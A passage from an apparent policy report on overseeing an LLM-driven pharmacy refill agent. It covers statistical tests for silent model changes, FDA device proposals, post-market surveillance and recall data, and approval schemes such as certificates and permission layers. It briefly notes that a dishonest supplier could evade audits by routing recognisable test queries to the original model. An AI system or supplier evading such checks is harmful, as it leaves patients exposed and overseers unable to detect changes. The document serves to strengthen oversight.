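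If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result should be close to zero. To decide how far from zero is too far, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how large a difference arises by chance. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations tried. The pharmacy has no reference copy of a closed model, so it would have to use answers it saved during the approval tests.

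A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable once but not every night, because it would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Statisticians have a way round this that works like a bet. Suppose the unchanged planner departs from its saved proposal on 1% of the test requests, and a changed one would do so on 3%. (These numbers are invented.) The pharmacy starts with a score of 1. Each time a proposal differs from the saved one, it multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3. Each time they agree, it multiplies by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

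0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

so the score is like the holdings of a gambler in a fair game. Somebody who starts such a game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding $20. If the pharmacy raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however many nights the test runs. If the planner really has changed, the score grows and usually passes 20 after 200 to 300 requests.

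While nothing changes, the bet's score tends to shrink. After several months it would be so close to zero that it would take a very long time to rise again after a real change. The pharmacy could avoid this by resetting the score to 1 every week. It should then expect no more than about 2.6 false alarms a year, though a change in the middle of the week might go unnoticed until the next reset.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a test of this family to monitor one kind of behaviour, such as how toxic a model's answers are. The user can set a tolerance so that small shifts don't raise an alarm. To measure false alarms with the tolerance at zero, the researchers compared each of ten versions of Llama 3 with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 samples. Nine versions never set off an alarm, and the tenth did in two of its 24 runs (8%), so the overall rate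 was below 1%. The test detected deliberately corrupted models more often as it received more samples.

For the pharmacy, a test with a tolerance is probably more useful than one that reacts to any difference. Suppliers adjust their systems constantly, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every change of chip. The test's score should depend on what the planner decides, such as how often it refers patients. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares features of the writing, which would suit the planner's summaries for pharmacists better than its proposals, which are only lines of data.

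Partial changes are much harder to catch. A supplier may try a new version on a tenth of its traffic before moving everyone to it. In the invented example, the share of differing proposals would then rise from 1% to only 1.2%. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection would need about 20,000 queries, compared with about 290 if every request went to the new version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures detection at different rates of substitution for this reason, and covers fine-tuned, quantised and wholly replaced models. Its test queries are also meant to be hard to recognise, because a dishonest supplier could otherwise send them to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one.

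The pharmacy can't tell from an alarm whether the new planner is worse, and the planner may have changed even if the test raises no alarm. For example, if the change affects only messages about swollen lips and the test requests include none, the score will stay the same.

### The FDA's question about supplier changes

In its nonbinding discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA asks how device makers should handle this problem. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency distinguishes between changes a maker introduces, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. Possible responses range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Covington says the FDA also wants to know which contracts and technical controls would let a maker detect and respond to a supplier's update.

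A maker can get a change authorised beforehand only if it controls when the change happens. If the supplier moves a model name to a new version, the device changes before anyone can submit anything. A strict rule requiring prior authorisation would in practice force makers to use fixed versions or local copies. A lighter rule would require the maker to retest the device after each update and record the result, but it would leave patients with an untested planner until the tests were finished.

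Existing quality rules don't cover this case well either. Lenz points out that they require new verification after a design change, but a generative model may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. A maker could follow the rules and still have no reason to run a test, because its records would show no design change.

### The proposed master file

A maker that rents its planner often can't say how the developer trained it, so the FDA asks whether developers could supply such information directly through a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer, or a platform that hosts the model, would file confidential information with the agency. With the holder's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents. Hall Render says a file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training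 data, known failures, results for different patient groups, safety guardrails and commitments about updates.

In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea with an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company that buys them, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug. LexBlog describes drug master files as a possible answer for drug companies that rely on outside AI models, because the models' developers may be unwilling to give them enough access.

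The comparison is weak on updates. Drug regulations require the holder of a master file to notify every company that relies on it, in writing, when the contents change. For models, Innolitics says the FDA lists "update notification commitments" as something a file might include, so a device maker's right to notice could depend on what the developer chose to promise. A file about a planner could also be out of date within months, whereas a capsule recipe may stay the same for years.

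A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. As Applied Clinical Trials reports, each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The same model might be used in a refill agent, an insulin adviser and a tool that drafts letters, each with different instructions and different consequences when the model errs. A general file could not establish how often the model overlooks a remark about swollen lips. The file would mainly spare reviewers from asking the same questions about the same model in every submission.

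The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose", a phrase Innolitics quotes from the agency's question on the subject. This is probably because a large developer sells one model to customers in every industry, and medical device makers are a small part of that market. Another likely reason is that filing would mean describing its training data to a government agency, updating the description with each release and possibly accepting limits on how fast it can change the product, while most of the benefit would go to the device makers. Innolitics thinks developers could use such disclosures to win medical customers, but that would work only if device makers were willing to give up a better model for one with better documentation.

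Without such a file, even basic facts about the model in a cleared device can be unclear. UpDoc announced that its cleared insulin software uses large language models, but a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device with generative AI. The company and the department may be using different definitions, but a clinic would have to find out whether the cleared software contains a large language model before it could ask what happens when UpDoc's supplier updates it.

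### Who should watch for changes?

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that those companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That argument is convincing up to a point, since a hospital usually can't tell which model a product contains. But "technology companies" covers both the device maker and the model's supplier, and only the supplier knows when it has changed the model.

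Device companies were less specific about supplier updates. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that leadership from the FDA mattered most. Elad Walach, who runs the medical imaging company Aidoc, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which drew on the views of device makers and foundation-model providers, asked the FDA to increase its requirements gradually with risk. That approach would favour a range of responses to supplier updates over one rule for every new version.

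According to MedTech Dive, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA in an earlier consultation that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after release. It said models that keep learning might need special checks. A rented planner fits neither description. It looks locked because it doesn't learn from the pharmacy's patients, but its supplier can replace it overnight.

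The disagreement about whether the FDA needs new rules predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them.

### The price of staying on one version

When the planner stays at a fixed version, the pharmacists learn which messages it misreads, and the pharmacy's old test results remain relevant. But the Consumer Technology Association argued, in a letter to the FDA written before the discussion paper, that forcing generative AI into a static form would undermine "rapid safety updates".

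Staying on an old version is risky when the planner reads messages from strangers. Suppose researchers publish a sentence that makes the pharmacy's version ignore any symptom mentioned after it, and the supplier corrects the weakness in the next release. A pharmacy still on the old version would keep making dangerous renewals, and anyone could read how to cause them. The FDA's lighter treatment of pure security fixes would seldom help, because the training that corrects the weakness may also change how the planner handles ordinary requests.

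Waiting also makes the eventual replacement larger. If the pharmacy skips three releases and the supplier then retires the old version, the pharmacy has to deal with several rounds of changed behaviour at once, by a deadline the supplier sets.

A sensible compromise is to keep the approved version in use and shadow-test each successor when the supplier releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice. Even if the invented pharmacy waited for a 60-day notice, it would still have about five weeks after collecting its cases, during which pharmacists could read the disagreements and the pharmacy could stage the release. A service as small as Doctronic's would receive only about 500 requests in those 60 days, so it would have to rely on old requests and specially written ones, or start much earlier.

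The pharmacy also needs a way to operate when no tested planner is available, either because a version has disappeared or because a nightly check has raised an alarm. This is simple to arrange, since the fixed permission layer can refuse every proposal and pass each request to a pharmacist. It is harder to have enough pharmacists on duty to handle 1,000 requests a day.

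## What does monitoring after release catch, and what does it miss?

Comparing two planners on 23,500 requests would still miss a doubling of wrong renewals one time in five, and no test includes the messages patients will write next year. The pharmacy therefore has to keep looking for mistakes after a new planner starts handling real requests, which medical device regulators call post-market surveillance. This monitoring is necessary because the refill agent's most dangerous mistakes are permitted actions, which the permission layer logs as normal renewals.

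### From an injury to a recall

Suppose the refill agent counts as a medical device and its planner misses the remark about swollen lips. The patient takes the renewed lisinopril, her throat swells, and she spends a night in hospital.

The regulator may learn of this through an adverse-event report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American rules. A maker must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and about any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The reports go into a database called MAUDE. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that doctors and patients may also report, but don't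 have to.

A maker can report only what it hears about. The doctor who treats this patient's swelling knows that lisinopril can cause it and may record only a drug reaction. Nobody will connect the injury with the planner unless someone asks why the pharmacy renewed the prescription.

The maker can monitor performance without waiting for an injury. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes FDA draft guidance from 2025: "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Yoo and Bailey write in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick, that the plan should let the maker detect a change in performance, find its cause and correct it promptly.

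The refill agent could make more mistakes after release even if its planner were identical to the one the maker tested. Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the patients change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same patient changes. The agent would face covariate shift if the pharmacy opened a branch near a retirement home, and concept drift if a new guideline made a routine renewal unsafe.

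Monitoring can catch some changes through simple counts. If the old planner referred 100 of its 1,000 daily requests to a pharmacist, chance would typically move that number by about ten either way, so a fall to 70 after a planner change would stand out within a day or two. But the count wouldn't show whether the new planner had stopped referring harmless requests or had begun to miss dangerous ones.

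Someone has to read the messages to find that out. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI suggests that independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. According to Innolitics, the paper also suggests watching for drift and periodically re-benchmarking the device, which means running it through its approval tests again and applying the original pass marks.

When one of these methods reveals a problem, the maker investigates. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, lists the facts an investigator should establish, including the model version, system prompt, settings and guardrails in use at the time, and whether any input data was missing or out of date. The investigator also records whether existing monitoring should have caught the failure, and whether the hospital can fix it alone or needs the vendor.

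For the patient with swollen lips, the log would show that the permission layer and executor worked correctly. The maker could then send her message to the planner 100 times to see how often it misses the remark, and search past renewals for similar messages.

Finally, the maker corrects the fault. It might add a fixed question about swelling or restore the previous planner. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product without taking it back, so a software update can count as one. In Europe, makers announce corrective actions in field safety notices. If the maker does too little, the FDA can in some cases order it to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, points out.

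### What the records of AI devices reveal

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor together accounted for 594 of the reports. Most of the reports about the bioMérieux system describe misidentified microbes. Many of these errors seem to come from limits in the library of known profiles it uses for comparison.

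Surveillance caught this fault after release, probably because a laboratory can repeat an identification by another method. The reports don't establish how serious the fault was. They also don't record how often laboratories used the system, so there could be 319 reports because the product was poor, because it was widely used, or because its maker was conscientious about reporting.

Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices generally. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with a general figure of about 13%. DarioHealth sometimes followed up but got no reply. Two reports in the sample were of deaths, and in both cases the family had not attributed the death to the device.

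A missing date would be especially damaging for a governed system, because an investigator couldn't tell which planner was running. The reporting tool's standard categories of malfunction, injury and death don't help either. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asks for extra fields, such as one for differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves.

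Recalls are a better sign that someone confirmed a problem, but they are slow. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalls took more than 1,092 days.

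These times start at authorisation, so they include any period before the fault appeared and don't measure how long a maker took to notice it. The newest devices had also had little time to be recalled. Still, 458 days is about three times the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. If releases kept coming at that interval, a pharmacy that installed each one would replace a faulty planner several times before a recall that took 458 days.

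Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the field safety notices of 18 European countries. They found neither a report nor a notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some, but public reports weren't a dependable early warning.

Standalone software, the group the refill agent belongs to, was recalled much less often (2.1%) than devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%). The difference could mean that software is safer, or that people notice a broken machine more readily than a wrong answer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices had fewer reported adverse events and recalls than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route, but the same doubt applies to that finding.

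An older case shows how a failure can go unreported. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. The researchers found this by comparing the alerts with what happened to every patient. When the model fails to raise an alert, nobody has an event to report, just as the refill agent's log has no entry for a request the planner ignored.

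### How long a doubling of wrong renewals can stay hidden

The refill agent's old planner makes one wrong renewal a day. Suppose a new one makes two, and the pharmacy learns of every mistake. Over nine days, the old planner would make nine mistakes on average and the new one 18. The pharmacy decides to raise an alarm if it counts 15 or more:

chance of 15 or more when the average is 9 ≈ 4%  
chance of 15 or more when the average is 18 ≈ 79%

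A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm limit and 80% power therefore needs about nine days of complete records, or 9,000 requests. This is far fewer than the 23,500 per planner needed for the comparison before release, because the pharmacy now treats the old error rate as known and looks only for an increase. After nine days, patients would have received nine more wrong renewals than under the old planner.

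Now suppose the pharmacy learns of only a share *r* of the mistakes. It needs to hear of just as many to reach the same conclusion, so

days needed ≈ 9 / *r*

If *r* is 5%, the pharmacy needs 180 days to get enough reports to know that the planner is worse, and patients receive 180 extra wrong renewals in the meantime. The two Claude Fable releases were 153 days apart, so a pharmacy that kept up with them would typically replace the planner before then.

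The 5% is an assumption, since the studies of MAUDE don't establish what share of AI mistakes people report. The calculation also assumes that the number of requests stays constant, that mistakes are independent, and that the pharmacy counts from the day of the switch. It also assumes that people report the same share of mistakes under both planners, which is doubtful. If wrong renewals double but the new planner writes more reassuring summaries and reporting falls from 5% to 2.5%, the pharmacy will still receive one report every 20 days. If staff are suspicious of the new planner and report twice the share of mistakes, the pharmacy may raise an alarm about a planner that is no worse.

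Sampling avoids this bias but takes just as long. If pharmacists read a random 5% of cases, they also learn of 5% of the mistakes, so they need 180 days and must read 9,000 cases. Doctronic's service in Utah is so small that even a 10% monthly sample of its renewals would contain fewer than seven cases. At the refill agent's error rates, doctors reading that sample would need more than a century to detect a doubling. The sample can reveal an error that affects one renewal in ten, but it is almost useless for detecting one that affects one in 1,000.

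The pharmacy can do much better by keeping the old planner in shadow deployment after the switch and having pharmacists read only the cases where the two planners differ. If the planners disagree on 2% of requests, pharmacists read 20 cases a day. In the earlier example, the new planner made about 1.8 mistakes a day that the old one would have avoided, and avoided 0.8 that the old one would have made. Pharmacists would need about 16 days, or 320 cases, to establish that the new planner was worse. They would still miss any mistake that both planners make.

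Monitoring after release can take years to catch a rare danger. If one request in 50,000 mentions swollen lips, the agent receives one every 50 days. A planner that misses all of these would produce about seven dangerous renewals a year. If the pharmacy heard about 5% of them, the first report would take 1,000 days on average. People are probably more likely to report a night in hospital than a harmless mistake, but the pharmacy would still be relying on injured patients to find a fault that it could find before release with 300 specially written messages.

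### What a replaceable planner requires

A wrong renewal may cause harm weeks later, because a patient can receive 90 days of tablets at once. Suppose the pharmacy changes planners on March 1, and on March 20 a patient reports a reaction to tablets renewed in February. If the pharmacy files the case by report date, it will blame the wrong planner. Every renewal record therefore needs the planner's version and the instructions, stored notes and permission rules in use at the time. If the pharmacy rents the planner, it should also record the result of its latest check for unannounced changes.

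The pharmacy also needs thresholds for stopping the planner, and it should set them before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad week. One threshold could be 15 mistakes in nine days. If the pharmacy checked each nine-day period separately, this threshold would cause between one and two false alarms a year. Checking a moving nine-day total every morning would cause more, so daily checks need a higher threshold or a test designed for repeated use.

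The pharmacy should act on a severe mistake as soon as one case is confirmed. If a planner renews lisinopril for a patient who reported swelling, the pharmacy shouldn't wait for 14 more cases. The permission layer could send all lisinopril requests to pharmacists until someone has investigated. This restriction doesn't require changing the planner, and renewals of other drugs can continue as usual.

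Stopping the planner is useful only if something can take over. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and in that time the refill agent would handle another 1,000 requests. The pharmacy can avoid this delay by keeping the old planner connected and practicing the switch, for instance by sending it a small share of live requests each month.

A rehearsal of the return to the old planner should use current data. Since the switch, the new planner may have written notes that the old one interprets poorly, and the pharmacy may have added drugs that the old planner never handled in testing. American medical device rules usually allow a return to the cleared version without a new submission, but that option ends when the supplier retires that version.

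Going back to the old planner doesn't help patients who already have the wrong tablets. Suppose the pharmacy stops the new planner after nine days, when about 18 of the 9,000 requests have led to wrong renewals, some of which nobody has noticed. Because every record includes the planner version, the pharmacy can find the affected requests, run them through the old planner and have pharmacists read the 180 or so disagreements. This would find about 16 of the 18 wrong renewals. The pharmacy could then contact those patients, which is the closest thing to a recall once an agent has carried out a decision.

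### Can stronger monitoring make up for weaker evidence at approval?

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device and rely more on monitoring after release. A maker might then get its product to market with fewer test cases or a smaller clinical study.

Innolitics argues for the trade, which it had already proposed at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It says that a study done months before launch measures one model version in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics stands to gain from the change because it sells engineering and regulatory services to makers of medical AI, including the test systems such monitoring would need. Still, its argument is stronger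 for a replaceable planner than for most devices, because a long study may produce results for a version the supplier is about to retire.

The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. According to MedTech Dive, its TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

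The main objection to monitoring is that it finds a bad product only after the product has made mistakes with patients. A shadow test before release could show, without harming anyone, that the new planner doubled wrong renewals. Even perfect monitoring allows nine extra wrong renewals, and monitoring that catches 5% of mistakes allows 180. Trading testing before release for monitoring afterward is therefore much easier to defend when the maker can show how many mistakes its monitoring will find, and when doctors can reverse the harm.

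There may also be little pre-release evidence to give up. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the 510(k) route doesn't require makers to test prospectively whether their devices work in the clinic. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. This only weakly supports keeping the studies, because the two groups differed in other ways. When the researchers adjusted for several of those differences, the results were too uncertain to establish that the studies themselves made a difference.

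The FDA may also lack the power to require monitoring after release. It leaves that question open, but Lenz thinks that the premarket proposals fit existing law, while the monitoring proposals may require new powers and the quality rules for manufacturers may need updating. A maker that already has approval has less reason to spend money on finding its own mistakes. If the FDA can't compel it to monitor, patients face the uncertainty without the protection that monitoring is meant to provide.

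The FDA's past practice is another reason for doubt. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance on other approval routes already allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about whether a device works, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Her firm sells regulatory advice to device companies, but she is skeptical of a change that many of those companies would welcome.

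### Who would do the monitoring?

Hospitals are wary of relying on monitoring after release because they expect to end up doing it themselves. The American Hospital Association says that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, since a hospital often can't see why an AI tool gives a particular answer. It also says that some rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor AI at all. It wants vendor standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further investigation and a duty to keep users informed.

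The association is still open to the trade. It suggests in its letter that a maker with a detailed monitoring plan could have several uses of a product cleared in fewer applications, in return for doing the monitoring.

Device makers are less willing to accept fixed monitoring duties. Their trade group, AdvaMed, warned the FDA in 2025 that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, agrees with hospitals that vendors should keep their products working well, but says that in her experience they don't always do so.

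Patients may notice harms that neither side counts. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience an AI mistake as extra visits, extra tests or confusion about why their care has changed. If the refill agent wrongly refuses a patient, the patient might spend a morning on the phone without the refusal ever appearing in an adverse-event report.

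The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work. A second language model could read all 1,000 messages a day, which no pharmacist has time to do. But if it comes from the same supplier as the planner, it may overlook the same remarks, and one update could change both. The pharmacy would have to test the supervisor on messages with known correct answers, and retest it whenever its supplier releases a new version.

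One clear advantage makers have over hospitals and pharmacies is that they can combine records from many customers. If ten pharmacies of the same size use the same planner and each learns of 5% of its mistakes, a maker that pools their reports can detect a doubling in mistakes in 18 days instead of 180. This works only if the pharmacies all run the same version and someone at each one has time to send the reports.

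## Should approval cover only the fixed part, each planner, or a range of planners?

An approver has to write down what it is approving before it can require tests or monitoring. For a governed system, it could approve the fixed part and admit any planner, approve each planner version together with the fixed part, or approve the fixed part with a described range of planners and a procedure for admitting new ones. It could also approve the whole system for a limited time while monitoring its performance, or require a certificate for every plan before the executor carries it out. An approver can combine these schemes, but each one misses a different kind of mistake.

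### The fixed part with any planner

Approving only the fixed part takes the least work, because the approver examines the code once. The authorisation theorem guarantees that no planner can get a denied action through, and runtime assurance in aviation uses the same idea. The scheme makes sense when the owner could accept the worst set of actions that the permission layer allows. Suppose the pharmacy had a second agent that only booked collection times during opening hours. The worst planner could book everyone for nine on Monday, which would inconvenience people but not endanger them.

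The refill agent is different. Its current planner refers about 100 of the 1,000 daily requests to a pharmacist. A planner that proposed a renewal for every request would get many of those 100 past the permission layer, which blocks only requests that conflict with the drug list or the pharmacy's record. If 20 of the requests that got through involved a danger mentioned only in the patient's message, the agent could make 20 more wrong renewals a day while complying with every rule. An approver who allows any planner has to accept that possible increase, not just the one wrong renewal a day that the current planner makes.

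Supporters of the scheme can reply that the owner should tighten the rules until even the worst planner is tolerable. A fixed question about swelling removes one danger, and a 30-day limit shortens a patient's exposure to the others. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of, but every added rule sends more harmless requests to the pharmacist. With enough rules, the system would become an ordinary web form, and the pharmacy would not need a language model.

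### Each planner version

An approver who wants the evidence to match the system in use can approve one planner at a time. An experiment by Kang and colleagues provides some support for this. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek changed compliance about as little as restarting the same model did, while swaps to or from Gemma changed it more. An owner could tell whether a swap had a small or larger effect only by testing that pair of planners.

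Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, builds reauthorisation into software. An agent carries a digital certificate that lists its model's provider, name and version, along with every tool it may use and a digest of each tool. When the agent asks for a credential, such as the key to the system that issues renewals, a checker takes four steps:

1. It follows the signatures on the certificate back to an authority that it trusts.
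2. It computes a digest of the agent's current tools and compares it with the one in the certificate.
3. It confirms that the credential is no more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If the owner changes the model or a tool, the old certificate is no longer valid, and a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again. In one of Zhou's tests, the software detected that an agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5 when its certificate named Claude Sonnet 4. In 90 normal runs with five cooperating agents, the software raised no false alarms and added about 10 milliseconds to a minute of work.

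Zhou treats the model as part of what an agent can do, and the conversation as an influence on what it chooses to do. This reasoning doesn't quite fit a governed system, where the fixed part determines what the agent can do and the planner only chooses. Fresh authorisation when the planner changes still makes sense, because the permission layer can't check the quality of the planner's choices.

The certificate's digest doesn't cover memories or preferences, so a new planner could receive the previous planner's notes without anyone having to authorise the agent again. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes a model's identity, which is stable until someone retrains it, from an agent's identity, which includes its system prompt and the tools it may use. The pharmacy's approver should use the agent's identity and add the stored notes, because the prompt, tools and notes can all change what the planner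 proposes.

A rented model is harder to identify. Zhou acknowledges that the certificate records only public details such as the name and version, and that a supplier could change what lies behind them. The proposed remedy is to replay recorded requests through the declared model and compare the answers. If *n* randomly chosen replays all match, then with 99% confidence the share of requests on which the answers would differ is at most

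1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

Fifty matching replays put the limit at 8.8%, which for the refill agent could still mean 88 requests a day. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 4,600 replays. The method also needs a model that gives nearly the same answer when asked the same question twice. Across nine models, Zhou found that the similarity of repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means identical. If the supplier changed the model before the pharmacy recorded the original answers, both sets come from the new model and the replay can't detect the change.

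The main objection to approving each version is still that reviews can't keep up with releases. Zhou answers that reissuing a certificate takes little computer time. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the person who signs also needs some reason to believe that the new version is good enough, and anyone who signed 520 times a year would soon stop checking. To reduce the signing, Zhou suggests letting one entry cover a family of tool versions and letting short-lived certificates renew automatically. A pharmacy that treated its planners this way would be approving a range of them.

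### A range of planners with an admission procedure

When approval covers a range of planners, the approver reviews the fixed part, the limits on which planners qualify, and the test each one must pass. The maker then needs no new approval to install a qualifying planner that passes, much as a medical device maker can make a listed change under a predetermined change control plan. At its best, this approach lets a pharmacy that knows its planner has a weakness replace it within weeks and still have evidence about its replacement.

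The range is hard to describe. A rule such as "any model at least as capable as the present one" can fail because a general ranking of models can be wrong for a particular agent. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, Gemma complied least often of the three models (91.2%) with neither an added role description nor a record of past decisions, but most often (97.1%) with both. A pharmacy that chose from a ranking made without its own instructions could therefore reject the planner that would work best with them.

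A more useful description covers what the maker can check about each candidate planner: which actions it can propose, whether its version is fixed, and how it scores on an exam that uses the pharmacy's own instructions and notes. Whether a planner qualifies depends mostly on its score, so the approver is in effect approving the exam. A planner may pass and still miss a danger that the exam didn't cover, and the maker, who runs the exam, wants the planner to pass.

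The approver can deal with the conflict of interest by having independent pharmacists grade the answers and by counting every attempt. The approver can't make the exam cover every danger, but one who reviewed each version separately would also have to choose test cases, and would be no more likely to think of a danger the exam missed.

### A limited time, subject to monitoring

Utah's pilots use this scheme. The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement with Doctronic lasts twelve months. The company may request one extension of up to twelve more, and either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. The argument for such a trial is that a new service has to run before anyone can learn how it performs, and that delay can also harm people. The Utah Department of Commerce, explaining a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, estimates that shortages of mental health providers leave up to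 500,000 residents without adequate care.

Utah's medical licensing board objected to the timing of medical review. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes its demand that "professionals with medical backgrounds review all proposals prior to implementation". The board also argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy (2026). The AI office replied that the service was "operating safely at the standard of care". In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials added that they looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.

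When this exchange took place in April 2026, a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went out. The results up to then were evidence about the AI and a doctor working together, and much weaker evidence about the AI alone. Elapsed time was also a poor measure of how much had been learned. The twelve-month term began in October 2025, but the service started only in January 2026, so by April half the term had passed and no renewal had yet gone out without a doctor checking it first.

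Legion Health's psychiatric pilot has pass marks, which Doctronic's plan lacks. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before Legion can move to monthly samples. That allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. These marks would stop a poor planner but not one slightly worse than the refill agent's. If doctors objected only to wrong renewals, a planner with an error rate of 0.5%, five times the refill agent's, would pass the second stage about 97% of the time.

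Shajari proposes tying an agent's authority to evidence instead of a date. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority at any moment depends on evidence that is valid and applies to the system in its current state. A trading agent tested in calm markets might need human approval for each order when prices swing sharply, then regain the right to trade alone later. Each change in authority gets a new number. If the agent queued an order under number 41 and its trading limit then fell, the number would change to 42, and the system would reject the order when it came up.

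If the pharmacy installed a new planner, the old planner's test results would no longer apply, and the agent would need a pharmacist's approval for every renewal until the new planner had its own results. This is a good answer to the objection that a twelve-month approval can outlast the planner it was based on. However, Shajari has tested the idea only with simulated trading, and warns that writing a requirement into such a system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. For example, the system can't reduce the agent's authority over missed remarks if nobody notices that they were missed.

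### A certificate for every plan

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) focuses on each plan rather than on the planner that produces it. The planner submits the whole plan in advance, including its steps, data sources, calculations and approvals. A separate checker, called a Permissibility Machine, compares the plan with a written policy, then issues a certificate, rejects the plan, or passes it to a person or a stronger checker. The executor acts only on certified plans. If events depart from the plan, such as when a tool returns something unexpected, the executor must stop, undo the work or ask for help.

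Both the checker and a permission layer that keeps a running total can enforce limits on a whole sequence of actions, but the checker can reject a plan that would exceed them before the first step runs. The burden of proof rises with the risk over six levels, from a log entry for a plan with no outside effect to external review for one that could cause very widespread harm. A prescription renewal would probably belong on the fifth level, which covers regulated or irreversible actions.

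If every certified plan complies with the policy, and the executor does only what certified plans contain, then everything the system does complies with the policy. Like the authorisation theorem, this holds for any planner and is close to true by definition. Liu Yanglet and colleagues also give a formula for how many plans get through. Let *g* be the share of proposed plans that break the policy, *m* the share that comply but fail to get a certificate, and *u* the share that break the policy but get one anyway. Then

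share certified = 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*

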